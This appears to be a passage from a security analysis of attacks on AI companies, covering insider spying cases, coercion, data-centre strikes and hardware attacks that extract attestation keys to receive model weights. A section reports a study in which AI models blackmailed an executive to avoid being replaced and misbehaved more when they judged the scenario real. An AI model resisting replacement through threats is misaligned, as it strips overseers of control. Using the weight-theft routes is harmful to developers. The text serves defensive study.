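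The alleged links to Saudi Arabia emerged at the hearings on whether to release him. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, describes WhatsApp messages he exchanged with a member of the Saudi royal family in 2025 and 2026. The royal was allegedly trying to recruit him for a planned AI project in Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors also say he had a one-way ticket there for 12 October, and the Saudi consulate offered to help pay for his release. Judge Alex Tse compared that offer to "a blank check" and kept him in jail.

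Offering someone a job isn't spying, and the complaint doesn't accuse him of working for a government. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) quotes a filing in which prosecutors wrote that he may have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government "or both". His lawyers deny that he was spying. They say that anybody could work in the room, that the electronics at his home were for household projects and that he often bought one-way tickets because he might have to return early for work.

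In November prosecutors reported finding hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. They say dozens contain meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, and that many of these include possible trade secrets. Nobody has recovered anything from the memory card of the recorder in the conference room. If that recorder was placed there on about 28 September, most of the recordings must have come from another source, such as an earlier device or a phone. In that case, OpenAI found the recorder within two days but missed other recording for weeks.

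The defence countered that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a foreign agent. On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and an order not to leave Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors have since asked a judge to send Alfozan back to jail. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

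The circuit board named in the complaint sells for $14, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device*. The main expense in such an attack is an insider willing to risk his career and freedom. Alfozan's job came with a salary of $385,000 and a profit-sharing package worth $2.2 million. An employee who saw a 40% chance of losing that package would need $880,000 to make up for it, without counting the salary or the risk of prison. If a government recruited him, it may have had to offer something on that scale, perhaps as a well-paid job at home. If he acted for himself, nobody had to pay him. The case therefore doesn't show how much it costs to recruit an insider.

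The internal AI tool also made the preparation easier. Asking colleagues where the executives meet is slow, and a colleague may remember the question. The tool could answer in seconds. He did not need to deceive anyone to get those answers, because he was entitled to use the tool and each question was the kind an ordinary employee might ask. But the tool also kept a record of his questions, which is now among the main evidence against him.

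The damage is unknown. OpenAI said soon after the arrest that it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. A month of executives' conversations could still be very valuable to a competitor or a government.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers, including the design of its specialised chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. According to the US indictment, he began copying documents to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year.

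During that time he also looked for ways to profit from the technology in China. In June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. By 2023 he had founded his own AI company in Shanghai and was telling investors that he could build a supercomputer like Google's. He did not tell Google about either venture. The indictment also alleges that another employee used Ding's badge to make it look as though Ding was at work in the US when he was in China.

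Google noticed some later uploads in December 2023 and questioned him. He said he had kept the files only as evidence of his work, and soon resigned. Google then learned that he had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as the head of his start-up. It searched his account's history only after that, and discovered the year of earlier copying.

Prosecutors charged him in March 2024. A year later they added charges of economic espionage, which is theft intended to benefit a foreign government. His lawyers argued that Google had made the documents available to thousands of employees and so hadn't treated them as secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. By then the government said he had stolen more than 2,000 pages. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each espionage count and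 ten years for each theft count.

The theft cost almost nothing, because Google had already given Ding the access and the laptop. He began copying before the start-up made its offer, so the offer can't be treated as the price of a bribe. He seems to have acted on his own initiative, hoping to get rich, which makes his case a poor guide to what an intelligence service would have to spend to recruit an engineer who had no such plans. It does show that a state may not need to recruit anyone if it rewards people who bring home foreign technology. Ding had applied to a Chinese government programme of that kind.

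How much the theft harmed Google is less clear. The jury had to decide whether he stole trade secrets and meant to benefit China, not whether anyone used them to build a working supercomputer. Two thousand pages on chips and networks would help an organisation that already had engineers and a supply of chips, but a thief couldn't run them the way they could run a stolen model.

### How the attacks came to light

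Most of these attackers gave themselves away. The gang that attacked M&S encrypted the company's computers, and whoever bribed Coinbase's support staff emailed Coinbase to demand money. Coinbase had already caught some of the workers looking at data they didn't need and dismissed them, but it realized the incidents were part of one campaign only after the email arrived. Ding appeared on stage as the head of a competing company. If the allegations against Alfozan are true, he left a device where somebody could find it and went back to look for it.

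An insider who only memorises ideas and describes them to someone on holiday avoids all of these mistakes and leaves no ransom note, upload or device for the company to find.

The known cases could give a misleading picture of insiders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 insiders are careless and 50 are careful, and that companies catch 80% of the careless ones but only 10% of the careful ones. They would catch 40 careless insiders and five careful ones, so careless insiders would make up 89% of the known cases but only half of all insiders. Anyone who judged by the known cases would think that insiders nearly always make obvious mistakes, and would greatly overestimate the chance of catching the next one.

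The bias also affects estimates of cost. A careful operation probably costs more than the cases above suggest, because someone has to spend months choosing the right person and then keep the contact secret. The cases also leave out most failed approaches. For every support worker who took money from Coinbase's attackers, several others may have ignored the offer, and few people who turn down a bribe describe it publicly, as one did for the BBC. An estimate of the cost of attacks through staff should include these failed attempts, as Herley recommends for any attack, but nobody has counted them.

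## When does coercion work, and when does it fail?

Coercion works best on someone who can quickly and irreversibly hand over everything the attacker wants without anyone else's help. Many cryptocurrency owners fit that description, yet most recorded attempts to rob them by force in the first half of 2026 failed. Some employees of AI companies fit it for some assets, mainly ideas they can explain aloud, but chief executives fit it surprisingly badly.

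### Robbing the owners of cryptocurrency

Anyone who has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can move the money in it, and no bank can reverse the transfer. Some robbers therefore threaten the owner instead of hacking the software. People in the industry call this a "wrench attack", after an xkcd webcomic about getting a password with a $5 wrench instead of breaking the encryption.

*Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) collects 105 such attacks from news reports published between December 2014 and October 2023. Most came from a public list kept by Jameson Lopp, a bitcoin security specialist. The robbers succeeded in 70 cases and failed in 29, and the outcome of the other six is unclear. About 71% of the attacks with a known outcome therefore worked, a high rate for a method that needs no technical skill. Ordekian and colleagues found no sign that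 security expertise protected people.

A wrench attack involves more expense and risk than the price of a wrench suggests. Groups outnumbered lone attackers by more than six to one, and each member of a group wants a share and risks prison. The robbers also had to find someone worth robbing. At least 27 victims were professionals or public figures in the cryptocurrency industry, and about a quarter of the attacks happened at in-person trades, where the victims had brought their cryptocurrency with them.

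The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) reports newer figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

| Period | Attempts that ended in a payment | Stolen | Sought, including failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 67% | – | $316m |
| 2025 | 49% | $58m | $180m |
| First half of 2026 | 26% | More than $30m | $107m |

In 2025 nearly half the attempts ended in a payment, but the robbers got only about a third of the money they were after. Either the biggest demands failed more often or victims bargained the robbers down.

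The success rate fell as attacks became more common, especially in France. Chainalysis thinks leaked personal data is the most likely cause of the rise in French attacks. A tax official allegedly sold files on wealthy cryptocurrency owners that included their addresses and holdings, and in January 2026 the tax-reporting firm Waltio disclosed a breach affecting about 50,000 users. Leaks like these make it easy to find people who own some cryptocurrency, but Chainalysis believes the new attackers choose among them less carefully than earlier ones did. Herley described the same problem, in which an easily obtained sign points to too many poor targets.

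Robbers have also turned to the owners' relatives and acquaintances, who were the targets in 25–30% of cases by early 2026 and in more than 40% in France. A relative may not have the key, and if the robbers are holding the relative, the owner may be free to call the police. This could also explain part of the decline.

The penalties aren't trivial either. By mid-2026 the French authorities had made about 200 arrests and were holding 75 suspects in custody. In the talk *Bitcoin 2025 Wrench Attacks*, Lopp said that police in Dubai had caught all the attackers there. He also noticed that the number of attacks roughly follows the price of bitcoin, which suggests that robbers respond to how much they could steal as well as to the effort and risk involved.

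### What the counts miss

Nobody has a complete count of these attacks. Lopp's list isn't comprehensive, according to its description as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. Chainalysis logged 19 attacks in France in 2025, while French prosecutors counted 67, according to Crowdfund Insider's *French Authorities Indict Offenders in Crypto Wrench Attacks and Targeted Kidnapping Ring* (2026). If the two used similar definitions, public sources missed more than two-thirds of the cases. The security company CertiK (2026) describes its own statistics as "the visible portion of a broader phenomenon", partly because discovering or verifying an attack can take weeks.

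Victims have good reasons to keep quiet. Some fear that publicity will attract another attack, and Lopp knows of people who were robbed more than once. DSHR's Blog (2026) points out that others settle ransoms privately. Ordekian and colleagues interviewed ten victims and experts, who described 11 attacks. Victims had reported only two of these attacks to the police.

Those interviews also suggest that the news misses some kinds of coercion more than others. Blackmail and verbal abuse accounted for six of the eleven interview incidents but only three of the 105 in the news. Eleven incidents are too few for a reliable percentage, but it makes sense that newspapers would report a kidnapping more often than a threat to publish private photographs. A spy who wanted an AI engineer's help would be much more likely to use a private threat than a kidnapping.

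The true success rates could be higher or lower because some cases are missing. Nobody counts the successes that end in private settlements, and failed attempts, such as a robber giving up at the front door, may not make the news either.

These cases are also weak evidence about employees, because nearly all the victims were private people giving up their own money. Attackers broke into a cryptocurrency company and assaulted its staff in only three of the 105 cases, and Ordekian and colleagues deliberately left out insider threats.

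### The conditions for control

Coercion attempts typically failed because the wallet was empty, the victim gave false access details, or the victim refused. In two cases the victim made the transfer, but the exchange held large payments for 24 hours, so the victim could report the robbery and stop the transfer.

Robbers have more trouble with people who keep their money in a bank than with people who hold bitcoin, because large bank transfers are hard to force. Rich people in both groups are equally easy to hurt, so the difference must be in what the victim can hand over.

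Four conditions follow from this. An attacker who uses force gets control when:

1. the attacker can identify the right person and reach them
2. that person can deliver the prize without anyone else's help
3. nobody raises the alarm in time to interfere
4. nobody can undo the result.

Even then the victim may refuse, and each of the four conditions can fail separately. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, all four hold only 41% of the time. The attacker usually can't check them in advance. For example, a robber often learns that a wallet is empty only after committing a serious crime.

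Bentham's Gaze's *$5 Wrench Attacks* (2025), a summary of the same research, concludes that cybersecurity alone cannot protect the money of someone who faces a direct physical threat. That is slightly too strong, because a 24-hour delay foiled the two robberies. The delay was an ordinary feature of the exchange's software, and it worked because the victim could not remove it.

### Four possible victims

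The table applies the conditions to four people. The answers for the last three are judgements about typical companies, and a particular company could be much better or worse.

| Person | Can the attacker find and reach them? | Can they deliver alone? | Can the attacker finish before an alarm? | Is the result permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency owner who holds the only key | Often | Yes | Usually, since a transfer takes minutes | Yes |
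| Cloud administrator | Yes | Only with unusually broad access | Depends on monitoring | Yes for copied data, mostly no for changed settings |
| Researcher with access to weights | Yes | Yes for ideas, sometimes for weights | Likely for ideas, doubtful for weights | Yes |
| Chief executive | Easy to find, harder to reach | Rarely | Rarely, because others must carry out the orders | Usually no |

A cloud administrator manages the rented computers on which a company trains or runs its models. Most administrators can change only part of the system, and a careful company requires a second person to approve important changes. But someone with the kind of emergency access that worried RAND's interviewees is in nearly the same position as the owner of a bitcoin wallet. They may have less reason to resist than the wallet's owner, because what the attacker wants belongs to somebody else.

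Whether coercion works on a researcher depends on what the attacker wants. Explaining a training technique can take half an hour, but copying two terabytes of weights takes about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, and almost two days at a tenth of that speed. To get the weights, an attacker would have to detain the researcher for all that time, while colleagues or family might notice the absence, or release the researcher and hope that the fear lasts.

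An attacker who forces a researcher to reveal a training technique can't test it within seconds, as they could a password. If the frightened researcher leaves out a step or gets a number wrong, by mistake or on purpose, the attacker may find out only after weeks of computing.

The chief executive is the most tempting target, and companies spend money on protecting them. Coinbase spent $6.2 million on its chief executive's security in one year, according to DSHR's Blog. But most chief executives can't copy the weights or switch off a safeguard themselves. They have to tell somebody else to do it, and that person may question an odd order. The board can also dismiss the chief executive, and a successor can reverse the order. A coerced executive could still reveal plans or approve one harmful release. The danger is greater if the company lets the chief executive make such decisions alone, because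 they then have the kind of authority that makes a bitcoin owner worth threatening.

### Why losing secrecy matters

A victim of coercion can tell the police, an employer or a spouse about it at any time afterwards. This matters most to an attacker who wants to command a system or keep a hidden behaviour in a model, because the victim must stay silent for as long as the attacker wants to keep control. If there were a 2% chance each day that the victim talked or a colleague worked out what was going on, the secret would have a 98% chance of lasting one day but only a 16% chance of lasting 90.

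Strong encryption protects most people even though it can't protect a particular person from a beating, which is the best reply to anyone who takes the joke about the rubber hose to mean that encryption is pointless. Schneier argued in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, that intelligence agencies face the same economic limits as everybody else and that the best defence is to make surveillance as expensive as possible. A government that can break a cipher can read a million people's messages without any of them knowing, but one that can't has to go after people one at a time. If each threat cost $10,000, an invented figure, threatening a million people would cost $10 billion, and all of them would know about it.

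Lavabit, a small American email company, shows how an attack can fail once it comes into the open. In 2013 the US government demanded its encryption keys while investigating one customer, widely assumed to be Snowden. The keys would have exposed other customers' messages too. The owner, Ladar Levison, resisted until a court began fining him $5,000 a day. He then handed over the keys and shut the company down the next day. All the conditions for coercion seemed to hold, since Levison controlled the keys alone and couldn't take them back. But the government wanted to monitor future messages, and the shutdown ensured there would be none.

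The argument depends on exposure harming the attacker, so it is much weaker in a country where the police can torture suspects without consequences.

### Pressure from governments

Police custody meets two of the conditions automatically, because a prisoner is easy to reach and can't call for help. In 2008, Schneier relayed a report that Turkish police may have beaten a password out of a Ukrainian suspect, Yastremskiy, after they couldn't get past his disk encryption. The evidence is thin, because it comes from people who heard an American justice official joke about the case at a closed meeting, and nobody recorded the exact words. If the report is true, the case also met the other two conditions, because the suspect knew the password and couldn't undo the disclosure once the police had read the disk.

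Democracies mostly use the law instead. Coastal Carolina University's text calls Britain's power to demand decryption a "legal rubber hose". Refusing carries up to five years in prison in cases involving national security or child sexual abuse, and up to two years in other cases. A suspect who expects 15 years if the police read the disk is better off refusing, much as Ranum predicted of his conspirator. The threat works better on people with less to hide, and better still on companies, which have assets to lose and can't easily leave the country.

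A legal demand can also come with a legally enforceable order to keep it secret, which a criminal's threat can't. A British decryption notice can forbid the recipient to tell anyone about it, and a recipient who does can go to prison.

Secret orders to large companies don't always stay secret, because they have to pass through many lawyers and engineers, any of whom may talk. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted backups. The Washington Post revealed the order within weeks, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users instead of building a way in. In August the US intelligence chief announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, although the press later reported a second order limited to British users.

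Governments have also put pressure on AI developers openly. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a deadline to drop its bans on military use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military business. Anthropic refused, the department carried out the threat, and Anthropic sued. This was coercion in the broad sense, because the department threatened financial harm to try to change a model's safeguards. The department didn't need secrecy, and Anthropic could use the publicity and the courts to resist.

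An individual employee has fewer ways to resist, especially if the threat is to relatives in another country. In 2017, people working for the Chinese government brought an elderly man to the US to press his son, a former official living in New Jersey, to return to China. The son stayed, and in 2023 an American jury convicted three men over the campaign. In 2020, Saudi Arabia detained two adult children of Saad Aljabri, a former intelligence official who had fled to Canada. Aljabri says the aim was to force him back, but he stayed in Canada, sued the crown prince and described the case on American television.

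Both attempts failed, but people who give in rarely publicize it, so the public record is heavily skewed towards failures. A state that threatens an employee's relatives within its own borders avoids most of the risks a kidnapper runs. It can reach the relatives easily, its agents need not fear the local police, and the employee may stay silent for years to keep the family safe.

A state that threatens an employee's parents doesn't increase what the employee can deliver, so someone who couldn't copy the weights alone still can't. If governments do coerce AI researchers through their families, they probably get ideas more often than weights, since a researcher can describe ideas on a visit home. Employers who respond by treating staff with foreign relatives as suspects would make the problem worse, because those employees most need to feel safe reporting a threat.

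### Violence that seeks no control

Some attacks on people who run AI companies are not attempts to control the companies' systems. Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. According to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), authorities allege that a 20-year-old man travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman. Less than an hour after the attack, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was injured in either incident.

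Police say the man was carrying a document about AI's supposed threat to humanity that also contained threats against Altman. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder, one of them for a security guard at the house, and several other crimes. Nothing in this account suggests he demanded a password, a file or a decision about any model.

The attack was cheap. Police recovered incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. But we can learn almost nothing from it about the cost of getting into an AI system, because even killing Altman wouldn't have given the attacker access to one. OpenAI's weights would have stayed on its servers, and somebody else would have taken over his job.

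Violence can still influence a company without controlling it. Executives who fear for their families may publish less, move house or resign, and an attacker might hope to frighten a whole industry into slowing down. This is much less precise than coercion because the attacker can't choose how people react. Companies could just as easily become more secretive, or the public could turn against peaceful critics of AI. The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, which campaign about AI's dangers, both condemned the attack.

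### Blackmail by AI models

A threat can also come from the AI system itself. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers by placing each in a fictional company as an email agent with instructions to promote American interests. The model then found messages showing that the company was changing its strategy, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair.

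Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Blackmail was very rare in a control version where the executive wanted to keep the model and the model's instructions matched the company's goals. Telling the models not to do this reduced the rate but didn't eliminate it.

Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. A real inbox rarely contains an imminent shutdown, a useful secret and almost no other way out, all within a few messages. They added that they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The 96% result shows that these models could work out a threat without anyone suggesting it, and that their safety training didn't reliably stop them from sending it, but it doesn't estimate how often a deployed model would blackmail anyone.

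The models may also have treated the scenario as a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably being evaluated. Tests could therefore make models look safer than they are. But the comparison isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation doesn't reliably show what drives its behaviour.

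Newer Claude models have done far better on this test, though some of the improvement may reflect practice on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) reported that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better and cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

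None of these experiments measured whether blackmail works, because the executive was fictional and never had to respond. The scenario was also close to ideal for a blackmailer, because the executive was easy to reach and could cancel the replacement, and anyone else had little time to intervene. A real executive could have told a colleague, who could have switched the model off.

People already use models to help with extortion. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to write the ransom demands. An agent that can read a company's email could further reduce the work of blackmail, because finding a secret about each employee used to take a person days or weeks. But threatening more people makes the blackmail harder to keep secret. If each victim has a 10% chance of reporting the threat, the chance that at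 least one reports it rises from 10% with one victim to 99.5% with 50.

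## What does physical access to machines and buildings give an attacker?

Physical access makes it fairly easy to disable an AI system, but it rarely lets an attacker control one. How useful it is for theft depends mostly on whether the attacker already has the machine. Researchers showed in 2025 that people with their own server can defeat the chip's main protections using equipment that costs less than $1,000. An outsider would first have to get into a guarded data centre, which costs far more than the equipment.

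### How confidential computing protects weights

A developer can encrypt its model's weights when storing them or sending them over a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Anyone who fully controls the machine can then copy the decrypted weights from its memory. A developer that rents machines therefore has to trust the cloud provider's staff as well as its own.

Confidential computing is meant to remove that need for trust. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how the chipmaker AMD does it for a virtual machine, which is one of several simulated computers sharing a server. Applied to a model's weights, it works like this:

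1. A security processor inside the chip creates an encryption key for the virtual machine. The cloud provider's software never gets the key.
2. The chip encrypts everything it writes to memory and decrypts it on the way back, so the provider's software can read only scrambled data.
3. The security processor measures the software that the virtual machine starts with and signs a report of the result. AMD's certificates confirm that the signature came from a genuine AMD chip.
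4. The owner of the weights checks the report and sends the key that unlocks them only if the chip is genuine and the software is the right version.

The last two steps, called attestation, identify the software but can't show that it's safe, so a program with a backdoor gets a valid report too. The design also can't stop the provider from switching the machine off.

AMD's design doesn't protect against someone who tampers with a running machine's hardware either. The same company usually owns the building and runs the software in it. Asad and colleagues point out that the design relies on that company to guard the hardware but treats its software as hostile.

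Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives the security of model weights as one of two main reasons for adopting this protection. NVIDIA has published a design in which customers run a developer's model on their own premises while the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. In this design, a customer who wanted to steal the weights would already have physical access to the machine.

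### What the 2025 studies broke

Three sets of findings from autumn 2025 showed that a hardware attack needs little equipment. In each, researchers fitted a small device between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Protections defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, on servers with older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory |
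| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory |

The first two costs come from The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025), and the third comes from *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026). Chuang and colleagues note that earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They built theirs with second-hand equipment and simple tools, and believe a hobbyist could do the same.

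All three attacks work because chipmakers, to gain speed and protect more memory, chose encryption that makes the same data at the same memory location look the same every time. Someone watching the memory can therefore recognise values that recur. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version can protect a terabyte. Large models need that capacity, so AI developers are among the customers who benefit from the choice. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of AI and blockchain technology, describes the same industry-wide trend of giving up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for low overhead.

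According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the TEE.fail attack requires both physical access to a server and control of its operating system kernel, the program at the system's core. Anyone who owns the server already has that control, but an intruder in somebody else's data centre would have to get it separately. Published times for the attack range from three minutes, in the account Schneier quotes, to about 15.

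The most serious result was forged attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them produce valid reports for software running with no protection at all. They could also present an NVIDIA chip's attestation from a different computer as their own. NVIDIA's protection is exposed to attacks on Intel's partly because it depends on the processor. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's security levels, notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the processor beside them to isolate memory and verify code.

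A thief who can forge a report may never need to go near the victim's machines. He can buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to forge a report that the server is a safe place to send the weights. If the developer's system accepts any genuine chip, guards at the developer's data centre don't prevent this. The thief also avoids having to extract terabytes of weights, because he extracts only a short key and the developer's system sends him the weights.

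Forged reports could also let a dishonest host run a modified model while customers' checks confirmed that it was the original. Battering RAM goes further by letting an attacker write to protected memory as well as read it. None of the studies altered a large model this way, and changes made only in memory would disappear when the machine reloaded the weights from a clean copy. An attacker who wanted a lasting change would do better to tamper with the stored weights or the training data.

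### The chipmakers' reply

Intel and AMD didn't dispute the findings. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption doesn't protect against physical attacks of this kind, as it had stated in 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that position for the later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason.

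This position is reasonable for a company selling chips to cloud providers that guard their buildings. It's much less reassuring for a developer sending its weights to a customer's premises, where the product's main purpose is to protect the weights from the person holding the machine. Intel also doesn't plan to give the flaws a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which keeps them out of Mandiant's exploit figures.

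Chip makers have sometimes addressed attacks that their threat models exclude. After BadRAM, a related attack from 2024, AMD added a check at start-up, but Battering RAM got past it. In December 2025, AMD began releasing fixes, as an extra layer of defence, for another flaw that requires physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Intel offers a memory integrity mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, but only on newer chips. Those chips use DDR5 memory, which the published Battering RAM device didn't work with anyway.

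The underlying weakness is in the hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't fix the encryption on existing chips with an update, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Work in 2026 has therefore concentrated on proving where a machine is. In Sakurai's system, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each chip it owns, and a developer accepts only chips on the organisation's list. An attacker who extracts a key from their own server can still forge reports, but the developer will reject them because they carry the identifier of an unlisted chip. The check adds only about five milliseconds.

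Intel is developing its own version for its chips. In July, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) set out a draft format for a signed statement of who owns a machine. Both schemes assume that the owner keeps intruders away from the hardware. They would stop a thief with a server at home but not a bribed technician in the right building, and they don't help if the organisation named on the certificate is stealing the weights.

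Physical access isn't always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the secret behind attestation from AMD's older Milan processors. An attacker who already controls the server's software on those machines therefore doesn't need anyone to open the case.

### What an attack costs once guards count

The $50 device in the headlines is the cheapest part of the attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at Ritual, a company that depends on trusted execution environments (TEEs), lists armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control around a server at Google. An intruder would have to get past all of these, install the device on a running machine, and leave with the data.

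Suppose recruiting a technician and arranging time alone with the right server costs $500,000, an invented figure. Reducing the cost of equipment from $170,000 to $1,000 then lowers the total from $670,000 to $501,000, or by about a quarter. An attacker who already has the server pays only for the equipment, so the same change lowers their total by more than 99%. The 2025 studies therefore matter most when the attacker is the one hosting the server.

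The outsider's attempt may also fail. If he has a 50% chance of recruiting the technician, a 60% chance of getting enough time unobserved and a 50% chance of controlling the server's software, he has only a 15% chance of succeeding at all three. At $501,000 an attempt, each success costs about $3.3 million on average if he pays in full for failed attempts. That is similar to a broker's offer for a set of Chrome exploits. The cost could be much lower if the technician volunteered, as the Google engineer did.

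Researchers disagree about how noticeable such an attack would be. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the Battering RAM team works, suggests that maintenance staff or a government could carry it out without leaving a trace. The author from Ritual calls it "loud" because several people must know about it. Both could be right, since the machine may keep no record of the attack but the people involved could still reveal it, as with coercion.

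A government that can compel a cloud provider to hand over data doesn't have to get anyone into the building. The Ritual author expects that a state would simply order the provider to do this in secret, and points out that the US issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. Those letters cover only certain records, such as subscriber and billing details, so the example overstates what they can do, but other legal orders reach further.

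Physical access also includes access to the building itself. A meeting room, such as the one at OpenAI where staff found a recorder, is much easier to enter than a server hall.

### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, attackers showed that they could disable commercial data centres without getting anyone inside. On 1 March, Iranian missiles and drones hit targets in and around Dubai in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, at first reported only that "objects" had struck one of its sites in the United Arab Emirates at about 4:30 p.m. local time, causing sparks and a fire. AWS also said on its status page, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, that the fire department cut power to the site and its generators while fighting the fire.

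AWS said the next day that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged equipment there (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings' structure and disrupted their power supply, according to the company's statement in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. Some later coverage describes all three sites as struck, but AWS reported direct hits on only two.

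Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new kind of war* that outages from the attacks affected banking and payments. Cloud providers divide each region into separate zones so that customers who use several can keep running if one fails. In the Emirates, customers reported outages in two zones at once, which would have left anyone relying on only those two without a backup.

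Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected recovery to be "prolonged" because of the physical damage. Later in March the Bahrain region had further trouble. According to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*, the AWS status page didn't list this as a new event and still showed services there as disrupted, with no update since 3 March. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much of the later disruption came from the original damage.

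The weapons were probably cheap compared with the damage. Public estimates for a Shahed, Iran's best-known attack drone, mostly run from $20,000 to $50,000, although AWS didn't identify the type that hit its sites. The greater risk to an attacker is retaliation, but Iran was already at war, so it had less to lose from one more strike than a country at peace would. RAND's experts gave armed break-ins low scores for stealing weights, and the Gulf strikes don't contradict them, because a drone strike can't steal weights.

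These were also general-purpose data centres, and nothing in AWS's statements suggests that they were being used to train a leading AI model. What happened to them is still evidence about how vulnerable AI developers' data centres are, because those also need power, cooling and networks.

### Why destroying a data centre is easier than commanding it

An attacker can disable a data centre by breaking any one of the things it depends on. To control it, they need all of those things to keep working and to respond to their commands. An attack tree would show disabling the data centre as a set of alternatives and controlling it as a series of steps.

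Suppose a data centre depends on power, cooling, a network, machines and staff, and an attacker has an independent 50% chance of getting each. The attacker then has a 97% chance of getting at least one, which may be enough to stop the site, and a 3% chance of getting all five. The real chances aren't independent, since soldiers who take the building may get several at once, but they would still lack whatever the site needs from outside the building.

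Soldiers who seize a data center don't automatically get the passwords and keys that control the machines, or the engineers who know how to operate them. The owner can cancel logins, cut the network connection or have the power company turn off the supply. Weights held in memory are lost when the power goes off, and the soldiers can't use the copy on disk if they don't have the key. They could force the staff on site to help, but the staff may not have the authority to unlock anything.

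A developer with copies of its model in several places can also keep using it after losing one site. The occupiers could sell the site's expensive chips or eventually run other software on them, but they would have stolen computing power without gaining control of the model.

Destroying machines requires no passwords or cooperation, but it can't erase copies of a model stored elsewhere or what the engineers know. An attacker who wants to stop a model permanently would have to find every copy, but destroying the machines training the next model may be enough for one who only wants to delay it.

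### Threatening sabotage to deter rivals

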